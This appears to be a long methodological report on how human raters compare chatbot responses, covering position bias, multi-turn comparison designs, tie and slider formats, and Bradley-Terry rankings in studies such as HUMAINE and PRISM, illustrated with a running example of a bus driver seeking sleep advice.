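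But 50 words, while enough for a recipe suggestion or an opinion on a tax, is too short for a cover letter, a worked solution or a careful account of both sides of a controversy. The limit also favours models that write good short answers, which may not be the ones that write the best full-length answers. GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in a ranking that Kirk and colleagues calculated from Chatbot Arena's data, and some small open models ranked higher. They suggest that the topics, the participants or their incentives could explain this. The word limit is another possible cause, since it leaves a more capable model little room to show what it can do.

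The limit also did not completely remove the effect of length, as responses with more characters still scored higher. A model can write 20 words or 50 and still follow the instruction, or it can exceed the limit.

HUMAINE set no such limit, so its raters saw responses of the length that users normally get. However, if a model won by writing more, it would rank as though its answers were better. Researchers can also leave length unrestricted and adjust for it statistically afterwards, but this can overcorrect by penalising longer answers that are better because they contain more useful information.

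### Left or right, first or last

Raters may favour a response because of where it appears. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, participants assumed that its suggestions were ranked and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. A rater might also favour the last response, because it is freshest in memory.

Suppose raters truly prefer response X to response Y 55% of the time, but whichever response is on the left gains six percentage points:

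| Where X appears | How often X wins |
|---|---|
| Always on the left | 61% |
| Always on the right | 49% |
| On each side half the time | 55% |
| On the left in 80% of comparisons | 58.6% |

If raters favor one side of the screen, a worse response that always appears there can beat a better one. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because they all see the same arrangement, and the wrong result only looks more certain. Showing each order equally often, which is called counterbalancing, cancels the advantage of position.

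Choosing the side at random for each comparison works almost as well. With 63 comparisons, X might end up on the left 56% of the time by chance, which would raise its win rate by less than one point. This hardly matters, because the ordinary sampling error with so few comparisons is about six points.

Neither method corrects individual verdicts. Some raters still choose X only because it was on the left, and others choose Y for the same reason. These verdicts cancel out in a ranking, but they add noise when a developer uses them to train a reward model.

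The best-controlled measurement here found no position effect. De Langis and colleagues had 300 Prolific raters judge 1,000 pairs of responses, with three raters per pair and the sides chosen at random. Unbiased raters would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 59% of the time (*p* = 0.593). If the test covered all roughly 2,900 usable choices, the split was about 50.5% to 49.5%, with a margin of error of around two points. The six-point advantage in the example would have produced a split of 56% to 44%, so an effect of that size is very unlikely.

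That result may not apply to every study. The responses averaged about 136 words, and having to uncover the text may have made people read more deliberately than they would on an ordinary page. A rater comparing two long, unblurred essays may read the first, glance at the second and choose.

Two larger datasets contain a skew, but neither proves that position caused it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest tied. Most of the gap came from verdicts of "slightly better", where position would be most likely to affect the choice. But the researchers point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response's helpfulness separately, and those scores favoured the second response by a similar margin. A real difference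 in quality could explain this, but so could a position effect, because raters saw both responses before scoring either.

Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had a smaller skew. Its 40,476 comparisons, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), averaged −0.003. Coding tasks averaged −0.128, a lean towards the first response, but the other kinds of task leaned slightly the other way and cancelled it out. With 8,857 coding comparisons, the lean is too large to be chance, though it is small on a scale six points wide and could again reflect which models came first.

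*PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, shows how an unbalanced order can make it impossible to tell whether people are biased toward one position. Participants had to choose between two persuaders, and the correct answer was second in most of the examples they saw. If they chose the second option more often, the reason could have been position bias or correct judgment.

Human raters therefore seem to have at most a small position bias, whereas AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response on every criterion and in every language tested. Even a small bias can affect the result when two models are closely matched, and adaptive methods tend to select such pairs. Shuffling the order of the responses takes almost no effort, so researchers have little reason not to do it and report it.

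Petrova and colleagues don't say whether they randomised which model appeared as "Model A". Zhang and colleagues don't mention shuffling the responses when they describe how they collected Community Alignment. Order matters in that dataset because the first turn mixed one ordinary response with three varied ones. If the ordinary response always came last, a preference for ordinary responses would look the same as a habit of picking the last one.

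## Running the comparison over several turns

In the first turn of a comparison, every model answers the same message. After that, the conversations differ. Ruth, the bus driver who can't sleep after late shifts, got nine tips from model A, and two suggestions and a question about her hours from model B. Her next message will depend on what she has read, and each model will receive it with a different conversation history. If B then gives the better response, B may be the better model, but its first response may also have made the second turn easier, or Ruth's message may have suited it.

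Researchers could avoid the problem by stopping after one turn, but they would miss faults that take longer to appear, such as a model repeating itself or forgetting what the user said. If they continue, they have to decide which models receive the next message and which responses go into the history.

### Sending each message to both models

In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues used a single text box to send the same user messages to both models. The median conversation had six turns, twice the minimum.

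When Ruth replies that she finishes at half past midnight, B treats this as the answer to its question and suggests a routine for when she gets home. A's conversation contains only a request for help, its own nine tips and then a time of day. A might ask what happens at half past midnight, and Ruth might mark it down for being slow. It might instead guess what she means and rewrite its tips around her shift. In that case, A would benefit from information that only B had asked for, which would remove some of the advantage B gained by asking.

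A follow-up can also fit A's response but not B's. If A suggested blackout curtains, Ruth might ask whether cheap ones work, although B never mentioned curtains. By the end, each model has answered a message meant for the other, and Ruth's verdict partly reflects how well each one handled such a message.

This probably matters less for factual questions than for advice. Someone asking factual questions mostly directs the conversation themselves, so the same questions work with both models. When Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify HUMAINE's conversations, it labelled 71.5% as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. HUMAINE's overall ranking may therefore be affected little, but a ranking for advice would be less trustworthy.

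### Continuing with the winner

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues avoided mismatched replies by continuing with only the model that scored highest in the opening turn, with ties broken at random. That model supplied both responses in every later turn.

If Ruth scores B highest, only B receives her answer about when she finishes work, and she then compares two versions of a bedtime routine from B. Nobody finds out whether A would have given better advice with the same information. If she had liked A's nine tips slightly more, the conversation would have continued with A, and she would not have answered B's question.

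If only the model with the preferred opening response continues, that first choice determines what evidence researchers can collect later. The average PRISM model appeared in about 1,431 conversations. If raters preferred a model's opening response in 10% of them, it would continue in only about 143, and these would be unusual because the model opened well in all of them. Raters would rarely see a model give a poor opening response and then improve once the user explains more.

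Recruiting more raters wouldn't solve this, because the same filter would apply to them. Researchers could instead continue some conversations with a model picked at random from those that answered the opening message. If they did this in one conversation in five, with four models each time, every model would continue in at least 5% of its conversations. The drawback is that some raters would have to keep talking to a model they had just rated lower.

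Path dependence also affects how to read PRISM's scores. The average score rose after the first turn, but the lower-scoring models had already gone, so the rise doesn't show that models improve as a conversation goes on. The range between the highest and lowest scores narrowed partly because the responses were more alike, but it would have narrowed anyway because there were fewer scores. On average, the range of four numbers drawn from a bell curve is about 1.8 times the range of two drawn from the same curve.

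PRISM contains 27,172 turns, but only the 8,011 opening turns compare different models. The other 70% compare responses from the same model, so they can't be used to rank models against each other.

### Choosing a response at every turn

Researchers can also give both models the same history by adding only one of the two responses each turn. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers choose between two models' responses after every message. Both models then continued from the chosen response. If Ruth chose B's response, A's history would also include B's question about her shift, so both models would have the context for her answer.

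The drawback is that each model continues a conversation partly written by its rival. A model that tends to repeat itself has less to repeat if raters keep rejecting its responses, and one that loses track of the conversation gets help from the better responses in its history. This method can therefore hide some of the faults that make longer conversations worth testing.

Raters in Community Alignment also made a choice at every turn, and wrote every message after the first themselves. In describing the procedure, Zhang and colleagues don't specify which of the four responses was added to the conversation history. It was presumably the one the rater chose, but anyone training a model on the later turns should check the published data, because a follow-up message may make sense only after the response it answers.

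One model wrote all four responses, so the conversation history contained no other model's text. But the researchers asked it for a new range of values at each turn. A grieving rater who chose a religious response would see another mix of viewpoints after the next message, rather than four religious responses. The data record which response people preferred at each turn, but not whether they would like a chatbot that kept the same values throughout.

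### Judging finished conversations

Other researchers separate the people who talk to the models from the people who judge them. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed judges two complete conversations side by side, one with each model, and asked questions such as which speaker the judge would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. Different people might have held the two conversations, so the researchers displayed the human lines in grey and told judges to consider only the models. They used whole conversations because comparing single responses can't reveal that a model repeats itself.

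This method also lets researchers test a new model by collecting conversations with that model alone and comparing them with saved ones from other models. Li and colleagues also had models talk to themselves, which is even cheaper but doesn't show how a model responds to a person. Even when a real person took part in the conversation, an outside judge knows less than that person does. Someone reading Ruth's transcript can tell that B's routine sounds sensible, but not whether it would fit her life.

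A more controlled version varies only the last response, so differences in the earlier conversation can't explain the verdict. *Amulet* (2025), a study of AI judges, used conversations with at least four user messages and two alternative final responses. However long the conversation, though, this design compares only one turn.

Comparisons of whole conversations are still uncommon. According to *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), existing pairwise preference datasets focus on single turns. The researchers built a dataset of about 11,000 multi-turn dialogues, but five AI models supplied the verdicts.

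### Can raters compare separate conversations?

Petrova and colleagues chose a single text box to keep the two conversations from diverging, as they would if one model gave a brief factual answer and the other a long tutorial. They argue that divergence would make some pairs difficult or impossible to compare fully.

That is a serious problem for any one pair. Ruth might discuss curtains with A and caffeine with B, then prefer B because she found caffeine more interesting. But over many conversations, accidents like this should help each model about equally often. They make the results noisier, but researchers can compensate by collecting more data. Li and colleagues found significant differences between chatbots even though the conversations they compared could involve different people. However, many of those were short chats in which people played assigned characters and got to know each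 other, so they probably varied less than HUMAINE's conversations would have.

Some divergence also reflects a real difference between the models. Suppose A's tutorial answers everything Ruth wanted to know, while B's brief answer leaves her with four more questions. An ordinary user would notice that difference, but sending both models the same follow-up messages partly hides it. Petrova and colleagues say their design compares models in identical conversational contexts, but only the user's messages are identical.

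The single text box is therefore a reasonable way to get a precise comparison from limited data, but separate conversations are also valid and come closer to ordinary use. Researchers can limit how far the conversations diverge by setting the task. Petrova and colleagues did this in their pilot study, in which 514 Americans each completed six tasks, such as planning a week's meals, with a different model for each. The pilot collected ratings rather than comparisons. To get comparisons, researchers could have each person do the same task with two models, in random order, although people might ask better questions the second time.

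### One verdict per turn or one per conversation

Researchers must also decide when to ask raters for a verdict. Verdicts at every turn are easier to use in training, but raters give them before they can see whether a response causes trouble later. Ruth might like a suggestion in the second turn and realise in the fourth that it would wake her husband. She can take this into account only if she is asked for a verdict at the end.

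Smith and colleagues tested both approaches on BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Facebook. They compared it with a version that had no minimum response length, one a thirtieth of its size, and one without its final training on dialogue. For the turn-by-turn verdicts, crowdworkers chose responses during their own conversations. For the whole-conversation verdicts, other people compared finished transcripts, as in Li and colleagues' method. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate when people said which model they would prefer in a long conversation. The turn-by-turn figures exclude the first turn.

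| BlenderBot's difference from the other version | Share of turns won | Share of conversations in which it won more turns | Share of whole-conversation verdicts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Larger model | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| Final training on dialogue | 82% | 93% | 70% |

When the models differed in response length, raters favoured BlenderBot more strongly if they judged whole conversations than if they judged turn by turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference is easier to notice across a full transcript. Raters favoured BlenderBot over the version without dialogue training more strongly when they judged turn by turn. That version's responses often made little sense in context, which people may notice more readily during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. These explanations are tentative because the study compared only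 three pairs of models.

The 93% figure also overstates how sensitive the turn-by-turn method is, because counting which model won more turns exaggerates a lead. If a model has a 67% chance of winning each of five turns, and the turns are independent, it will win most of them about 80% of the time. The share of individual turns won is fairer to compare with the whole-conversation result.

The two methods also used different kinds of judges, so the timing of the verdict may not explain the results. HUMAINE's raters gave a final verdict on their own conversations, and neither method tested this. Smith and colleagues ran a closer test in another experiment, where people talked to one model at a time, ticked boxes about each response and scored the whole conversation at the end. The final scores separated BlenderBot from the other versions better than the ticks did in all nine combinations of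 model and question. This suggests participants can give useful verdicts at the end, although a five-point score also carries more information than a tick.

Turn-by-turn verdicts don't necessarily take less time to collect, either. For each pair of models and each question, Smith and colleagues collected an average of 231 turn-by-turn choices in 5.7 hours of crowdwork, and 324 whole-conversation choices in 6.0 hours. The 231 choices came from only about 39 conversations, so they covered far fewer people and topics than 231 separate conversations would have.

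Researchers can collect both kinds of verdict if they can manage the extra work. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, crowdworkers rated individual turns and then the whole conversation, and based their final preferences on the combined scores.

### Whether early or late turns count most

Raters judging a whole conversation may not weigh every turn equally. Psychologists have found that overall judgements can depend heavily on what people saw first (the primacy effect) or last (the recency effect). The recency effect tends to be stronger when people judge immediately afterwards, as HUMAINE's raters did.

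Smith and colleagues found signs of a recency effect in the experiment where people rated one model at a time. Ratings of later turns predicted the final score better than ratings of earlier turns. But every conversation began with the user saying "Hi!", so the first responses were often greetings that revealed little about the model. Later turns may have counted more because they contained better evidence.

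Their turn-by-turn comparisons fit that explanation. BlenderBot's win rate was generally closer to 50% in the first turn or two and higher afterwards. In the first turn it did very badly against a much smaller version of itself, apparently because the smaller one said "Hi" or "Hello" more often. A one-turn study of these two models would mostly have measured which gave the better greeting. First turns are probably more informative in HUMAINE and PRISM, where raters could open with a real question.

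### Turn-by-turn choices in a longer role-play

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, collected choices over a much longer conversation. They used a scripted negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training software. At each of 23 turns, participants read the virtual agent's original line, written by a person, and an alternative written by a version of Llama 3. The order of the two lines was random, and participants chose the one that fitted the conversation better.

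The study had 38 participants, half of them from Prolific. Pilot testing suggested that judging all 23 turns in one session could tire people, so each participant judged either 11 or 12. Nineteen people judged each turn.

In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of the participants chose Llama's line. But its share ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, so anyone who had tested only turn 19 would have concluded that Llama wrote better lines than the human author. Testing many turns protects against being misled by one unusual turn, even when the rater never writes a message.

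After making their choices, participants rated both lines from each turn on several scales. Ratings of Llama's lines fell as the dialogue went on, while ratings of the human lines rose. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the difference shifted towards the human lines by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over the dialogue (*p* = 0.001). Participants' choices showed no significant trend across turns (*p* = 0.504).

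These results don't necessarily conflict. A choice shows which line someone preferred but not by how much, so the human lines could pull further ahead without winning many more choices. Llama's share of the choices also fell by an estimated one percentage point or so per turn, which would add up to a large decline over 23 turns. With so few people and such large swings between turns, Lu and colleagues couldn't distinguish that from no decline. They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge three more scenarios, each with over 30 turns. It also preferred the human lines, again without a significant trend.

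The script may have given the human lines an advantage, because Llama had to respond to trainee lines written to go with the original agent's lines. Llama 3 is also old and small by 2026 standards, and newer models may do better. The study is therefore better evidence about how to measure long conversations than about how well current models handle them.

### How long raters keep talking

When raters choose when to stop, few conversations are long. Kirk and colleagues required at least two turns and asked participants to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the number that continued dropped steeply after the second turn. Only 74 of the 1,396 participants stopped at two turns every time, but nearly half never went beyond four.

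Fatigue is one possible reason people stop. The average PRISM conversation contained about 8.5 responses of 89 words each, or roughly 760 words to read, and each participant was supposed to have six conversations. A HUMAINE rater who completed six turns had 12 responses to read, with no word limit. But people also stop when they have the answer they wanted, so a short conversation can be a sign of a good model.

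When raters decide how long to continue, later turns are hard to interpret because they come from more persistent raters and from topics that need more discussion. If a model solves most problems in two turns, its later turns will come mainly from the problems it couldn't solve quickly, and it may seem to get worse as the conversation goes on. A fixed number of turns avoids this, but some raters will have to keep talking after they have run out of things to say.

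Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that HUMAINE's short conversations can't show whether a model gets worse over a long dialogue, let alone over weeks of use. Requiring 30 turns from everyone would be expensive and tiring. A cheaper option is to give raters a long conversation that someone else has held and let them continue it with two models. Both models would start from the same history, and raters could test whether each one remembers what the user said at the beginning. But raters would understand another person's problem less well than their own.

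## Choices, ties, rankings and sliders

The answer format affects how much researchers learn about a rater's opinion. Suppose Ruth thinks model B's advice about sleep is slightly better than model A's, but neither is much good. Depending on the format, the researchers might record that B won, that the two tied, that B was slightly better, or that B scored 48 and A scored 41. Only the scores show that she thought little of both.

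### Choosing between two responses

A forced choice, which offers only A or B, is quick and nearly always produces a winner. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters would choose a side and look harder for small differences. Raters could avoid naming a winner only by skipping the task or marking both responses as too bad to compare.

The drawback is that raters with no preference have to invent one. If they choose at random, their choices cancel out in a ranking of models, but a reward model may be trained on a difference that nobody saw. Ties also reappeared in HelpSteer2-Preference when the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs because raters had taken different sides, and the researchers left those pairs out of training.

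HUMAINE's raters could also call a tie, as could those in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), who compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The researchers kept the ties in their data because having no preference is informative when the answers are otherwise the same. Some raters call ties much more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

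In a graded choice, raters also indicate how much better the winner is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point and eight-point versions, and notes that developers often reduce the answers to a win or loss before training a reward model. This can discard useful information. When Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight in training, their reward model's score on a standard test rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. Another method, which required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, brought no improvement.

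Raters also need to know what each grade means. Wang and colleagues' instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference define "better" as a gap of one or two points in helpfulness and "much better" as a gap of at least two, so a two-point gap fits both. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that slight preferences are less repeatable than strong ones.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes other ways to measure strength of preference. Raters can move a slider towards the response they prefer, or say in which of two pairs the responses are easier to tell apart and then judge that pair. Both take extra effort, so the paper proposes inferring strength from information that studies already record.

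### Ranking and scoring several responses

CoVal's raters ranked four responses, which can be ordered in 24 ways. A ranking gives researchers more information than a single choice, but raters have to keep four texts in mind. Community Alignment's raters only had to pick the best of four, which is easier but leaves the order of the other three unknown.

PRISM's participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues hid this number so that participants wouldn't use earlier scores as reference points, which would make scores in one conversation depend on those in another. They hoped sliders would encourage subjective answers and show how strongly people felt, and accepted that the scores would be noisier and harder to compare between people.

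*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* shows how differently people can use a scale. On its five-point scale, one expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81%. Average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

PRISM also contains evidence of noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a participant who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a participant's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points, but this doesn't measure typical noise because the researchers selected cases with large gaps.

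Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people had no real preference about the greeting. Participants may instead have scored it against the other responses on the screen. A plain greeting that seems fine next to three dull ones may seem poor next to a friendlier one, and hiding the numbers wouldn't prevent this.

### From four scores to six pairs

Suppose Ruth uses a slider to score four responses, giving A 81, B 77, C 73 and D 20. Her ranking is A, B, C, D, which implies a winner for each of the six possible pairs. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they converted PRISM's scores into pairs, and the last column applies it to Ruth's scores.

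| Pair | Gap in score | Winner implied by the ranking | Result with a five-point tie threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | A | Tie |
| A and C | 8 | A | A |
| A and D | 61 | A | A |
| B and C | 4 | B | Tie |
| B and D | 57 | B | B |
| C and D | 53 | C | C |

Converting the scores into a ranking discards the size of the gaps between them. Ruth thought three of the responses were about equally good and one was much worse, but scores of 90, 60, 30 and 1 would give the same ranking. It also discards the overall level, since scores of 24, 20, 16 and 3 would also give the same ranking. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses no further information as long as the pairs stay together. If researchers pool them with other raters' pairs, they can no longer tell that one person made all six judgements at once.

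The tie threshold keeps some information about the gaps, but it makes A tie with B and B tie with C even though A beats C. A different threshold would give different ties without any change in Ruth's opinion.

The six pairs in a ranking of four responses are not independent observations. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. Six separate choices could produce 64 combinations of winners, but a ranking allows only 24, because it rules out circles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A single mistake, such as skimming D and missing its best suggestion, could also affect all three pairs that include D.

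Treating the pairs as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the four responses are equally good and raters rank them at random. Response A is then equally likely to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its three pairs, which gives a variance of 1.25. Three independent coin tosses have a variance of only 0.75. The margin of error for A's win rate is therefore about 1.3 times (√(1.25 ÷ 0.75)) what it would be if the pairs were independent. PRISM's 8,011 opening turns could yield up to 48,066 pairs, but these would contain only 8,011 sets of judgements from 1,396 people.

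Taking pairs from a ranking also assumes that the other responses don't affect which of the two a rater prefers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, describes how a judge can violate this assumption by preferring A to B when C is the third option, but B to A when D replaces C. Ruth might find a list of nine tips pleasantly short next to a long essay, but too long next to a two-line answer.

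Ai and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their four versions in all six possible pairs. This requires more reading, because each version appears in three comparisons.

### When scores and choices conflict

People sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher score, a finding Ghafouri and colleagues trace to work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for similar conflicts in judgements of AI responses. Some raters scored single responses from 1 to 7, while others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three raters' answers in each format and checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the chosen one. The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs.

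This doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because 13 people gave the scores and a different 13 made the choices. Most of the conflicts were also mild. In 45% of pairs, only one of the formats produced a tie, and in 14% the formats produced opposite winners.

Much of the conflict between the two formats could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 40.6% + (45% ÷ 2) = 63.1% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater. The format may still have had some effect, because the comparison between formats combined three raters' answers on both sides, which should reduce noise and raise agreement.

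The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses to an instruction. Human raters then judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When the raters made choices, the system trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on scores won 39.2%. When they gave scores, the system trained on scores was ahead by about one point.

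HelpSteer2-Preference is a better test of whether people contradict themselves, because the same raters scored both responses on five-point scales and then made a graded choice. After Wang and colleagues combined the raters' answers and removed outliers, the choices correlated strongly with the difference in helpfulness scores (0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the five-point scale was too coarse to record many small preferences.

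The 0.90 probably overstates how well the formats agree. Raters gave their scores just before choosing, so they could easily make the two match, and combining several people's answers hides individual conflicts.

The formats can also give similar results when researchers combine many judgements. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for a set of texts correlated at 0.85 with scores calculated from people's pairwise choices. The format may therefore matter less for a ranking based on many raters than for a reward model trained on individual verdicts.

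### One verdict or several

Asking only for an overall verdict can hide a conflict between goals, such as what suits users and what suits advertisers. Ai and colleagues asked raters six questions about each pair, including which version they preferred overall and which advertisement they would be more likely to click. When the advertisements weren't labelled as sponsored, raters most liked the version with the advertisement late in the answer, but said they would be more likely to click one placed after the answer.

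Adding more questions only helps if raters can tell the qualities apart. In HUMAINE's pilot study, Petrova and colleagues asked participants to rate their conversations on 30 measures, such as accuracy, tone and transparency. They then used factor analysis to look for groups of measures that rose and fell together, and found that raters barely separated many of the measures. When they tested whether the measures reflected five distinct qualities, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so this estimate suggests that the ratings couldn't separate the two.

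Petrova and colleagues settled on four criteria: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity and adaptiveness, and trust, ethics and safety. They chose these partly by judgement, to balance the statistical results with useful distinctions between concepts. They then added a separate question about the overall winner, so raters pick the winner directly rather than having it calculated as an average of the four criteria.

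The measures within each criterion were highly consistent, but this doesn't prove that the four criteria are distinct, because someone who enjoyed a conversation may have rated it highly on everything. In the main study, however, some models' ranks varied by criterion. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on style, while Magistral Medium came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust.

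Tie rates also varied by criterion. Raters called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Across age groups, the rate ranged from 32% to 39% for task performance and from 17% to 20% for style.

These figures imply that raters often picked an overall winner without seeing a difference in how well the models did the task. Even if every overall tie was also a tie on task performance, more than a fifth of comparisons would still have had a tie on the task and an overall winner. Style or fluidity may have decided those cases. The question also asked for a "winner", which may have made raters reluctant to call a tie.

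### What the 65% could mean

The high tie rate on trust, ethics and safety may mean that the models behave alike, that the conversations did not test these qualities, or that raters cannot judge them. Petrova and colleagues raise all three possibilities, but they favour the second in their discussion.

A tie isn't good evidence that two models are alike, although some similarity is likely because developers train their models to avoid many of the same harms. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena and two related sites, where 30% to 40% of votes were ties. In the largest dataset, ties were about 37% more likely for very easy questions and 35% more likely for highly objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, since even the most unequally matched pairs tied only 4% to 11% less often. Voters gave overall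 verdicts, so ties on trust might follow a different pattern.

The topics people chose support the second explanation. In most HUMAINE conversations, people were looking for information, and sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. A model has few chances to behave unethically in a chat about a pasta recipe, and Ruth called a tie on trust for the same reason after her chat about sleep.

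But the criterion also covers reliability, which matters whenever someone asks for facts. The third explanation is plausible here, because if two models give different dates for a football match, a rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell which to trust without looking it up. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, and mistakes there are more serious and harder for most people to spot.

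Researchers could use HUMAINE's published data to compare tie rates by subject. If ties are common because most conversations don't test trust, they should be less common in conversations about health than about cooking. If they are just as common, either the models are alike or raters can't tell them apart. A new study could separate these explanations by inserting a dangerous mistake into one response and checking whether raters still call a tie.

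The answer format adds to the uncertainty. HUMAINE's raters could choose only A, B or a tie, so "both were equally trustworthy", "it didn't come up" and "I can't tell" would look the same in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the answers dramatically. In PRISM, participants rating a model on particular qualities could mark one as not applicable. Separate buttons for these answers in HUMAINE would have shown how often raters who chose a tie had judged the models equal.

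## Turning choices into a ranking of models

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons against model B, and B wins 60 of 100 against model C, but no rater has compared A with C. To rank all three, researchers need a rule for predicting the missing result. HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena both use versions of the Bradley-Terry model for this.

### From win rates to scores

The rule is easiest to follow in odds, or wins per loss. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B has the same odds against C. Bradley-Terry assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A should beat C in about 69% of comparisons (2.25 ÷ 3.25).

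Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Researchers can therefore give each AI model a score, a point on a line, and let the distance between two points stand for the logarithm of the odds. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the chance that A beats B is

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

where e is about 2.718. In the example, A is 0.41 above B, and B is 0.41 above C. Thurstone's method works in the same way but uses a bell curve to turn distances into win rates.

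Real results rarely fit a line perfectly. Suppose raters do compare A with C, and A wins only 60 of 100 comparisons. No three points on a line produce 60% for all three pairs, so researchers choose the scores that would have made the observed results most probable. These scores predict that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time, which gives A 120 wins in 200 comparisons, the number it actually won. The best-fitting scores always match each model's total wins in this way, even when they don't match the results for individual pairs.

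Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so researchers must fix one point on the scale, and a score of 1,300 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it.

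### Ties and groups in HUMAINE

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. As Huang and colleagues explain, Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, though researchers can also leave ties out. Suppose 21 raters choose A, 14 choose B and 65 call a tie. Counting half-wins gives A 53.5%, which obscures how strongly the raters who made a choice preferred A. Leaving out the ties gives A 60%, but that figure doesn't show that only 35 of the 100 raters made a choice.

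Petrova and colleagues avoid this choice by treating a tie as a third outcome. If A's advantage over B is *h*, and *v* measures how readily raters call a tie, the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are e^*h*, *v* and e^−*h*, each divided by their sum. With *h* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.22, these terms are 1.221, 0.220 and 0.819, and their sum is 2.260. A wins 54.0% of the time, ties 9.7% and loses 36.2%. With one point for a win and half a point for a tie, A's expected score is 0.589 points per comparison. A model's published score is its expected total against the other 27 models.

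Each of the five questions has its own value of *v*. For evenly matched models, *v* would have to be about 3.7 to produce the 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety. An advantage of 0.2 would then be worth only 0.535 points. Models can therefore score close together on trust even if the raters who see a difference favor one model as strongly as they do when choosing the overall winner.

The formula also makes ties rarer as the gap between models widens. With *v* = 0.22, the tie rate falls from 9.9% for equal models to 6.7% when *h* is 1. Tang and colleagues found that ties in open voting hardly depended on the gap, so this part of the formula may describe raters poorly. Any mismatch should matter less in HUMAINE, where adaptive pairing favoured close matches.

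The advantage *h* combines the gap between the models' overall scores with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Ruth's verdict is therefore evidence about the models in general and about how people over 55 differ from everyone else. The analysis starts by assuming that groups differ little and departs from this only as far as the data justify. A lopsided result from 30 people barely changes a group's adjustment, while the same result from 2,000 people changes it a lot. Starting from this assumption makes the age differences in HUMAINE harder to dismiss as noise.

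Petrova and colleagues also checked whether they could add the three adjustments together. They compared tie rates in combined groups, such as older Democrats, with the rates predicted from the separate effects. The combination of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in the US. In the UK, the combination of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50%, and the largest gap between observed and predicted tie rates was 8.5 percentage points. Some of this is probably chance, because the smallest British group had 26 observations, and a 10% tie rate in a sample that small has a standard error of about six points. The check provides little evidence about whether the adjustments to the ranking add up, because tie rates don't show which model people prefer.

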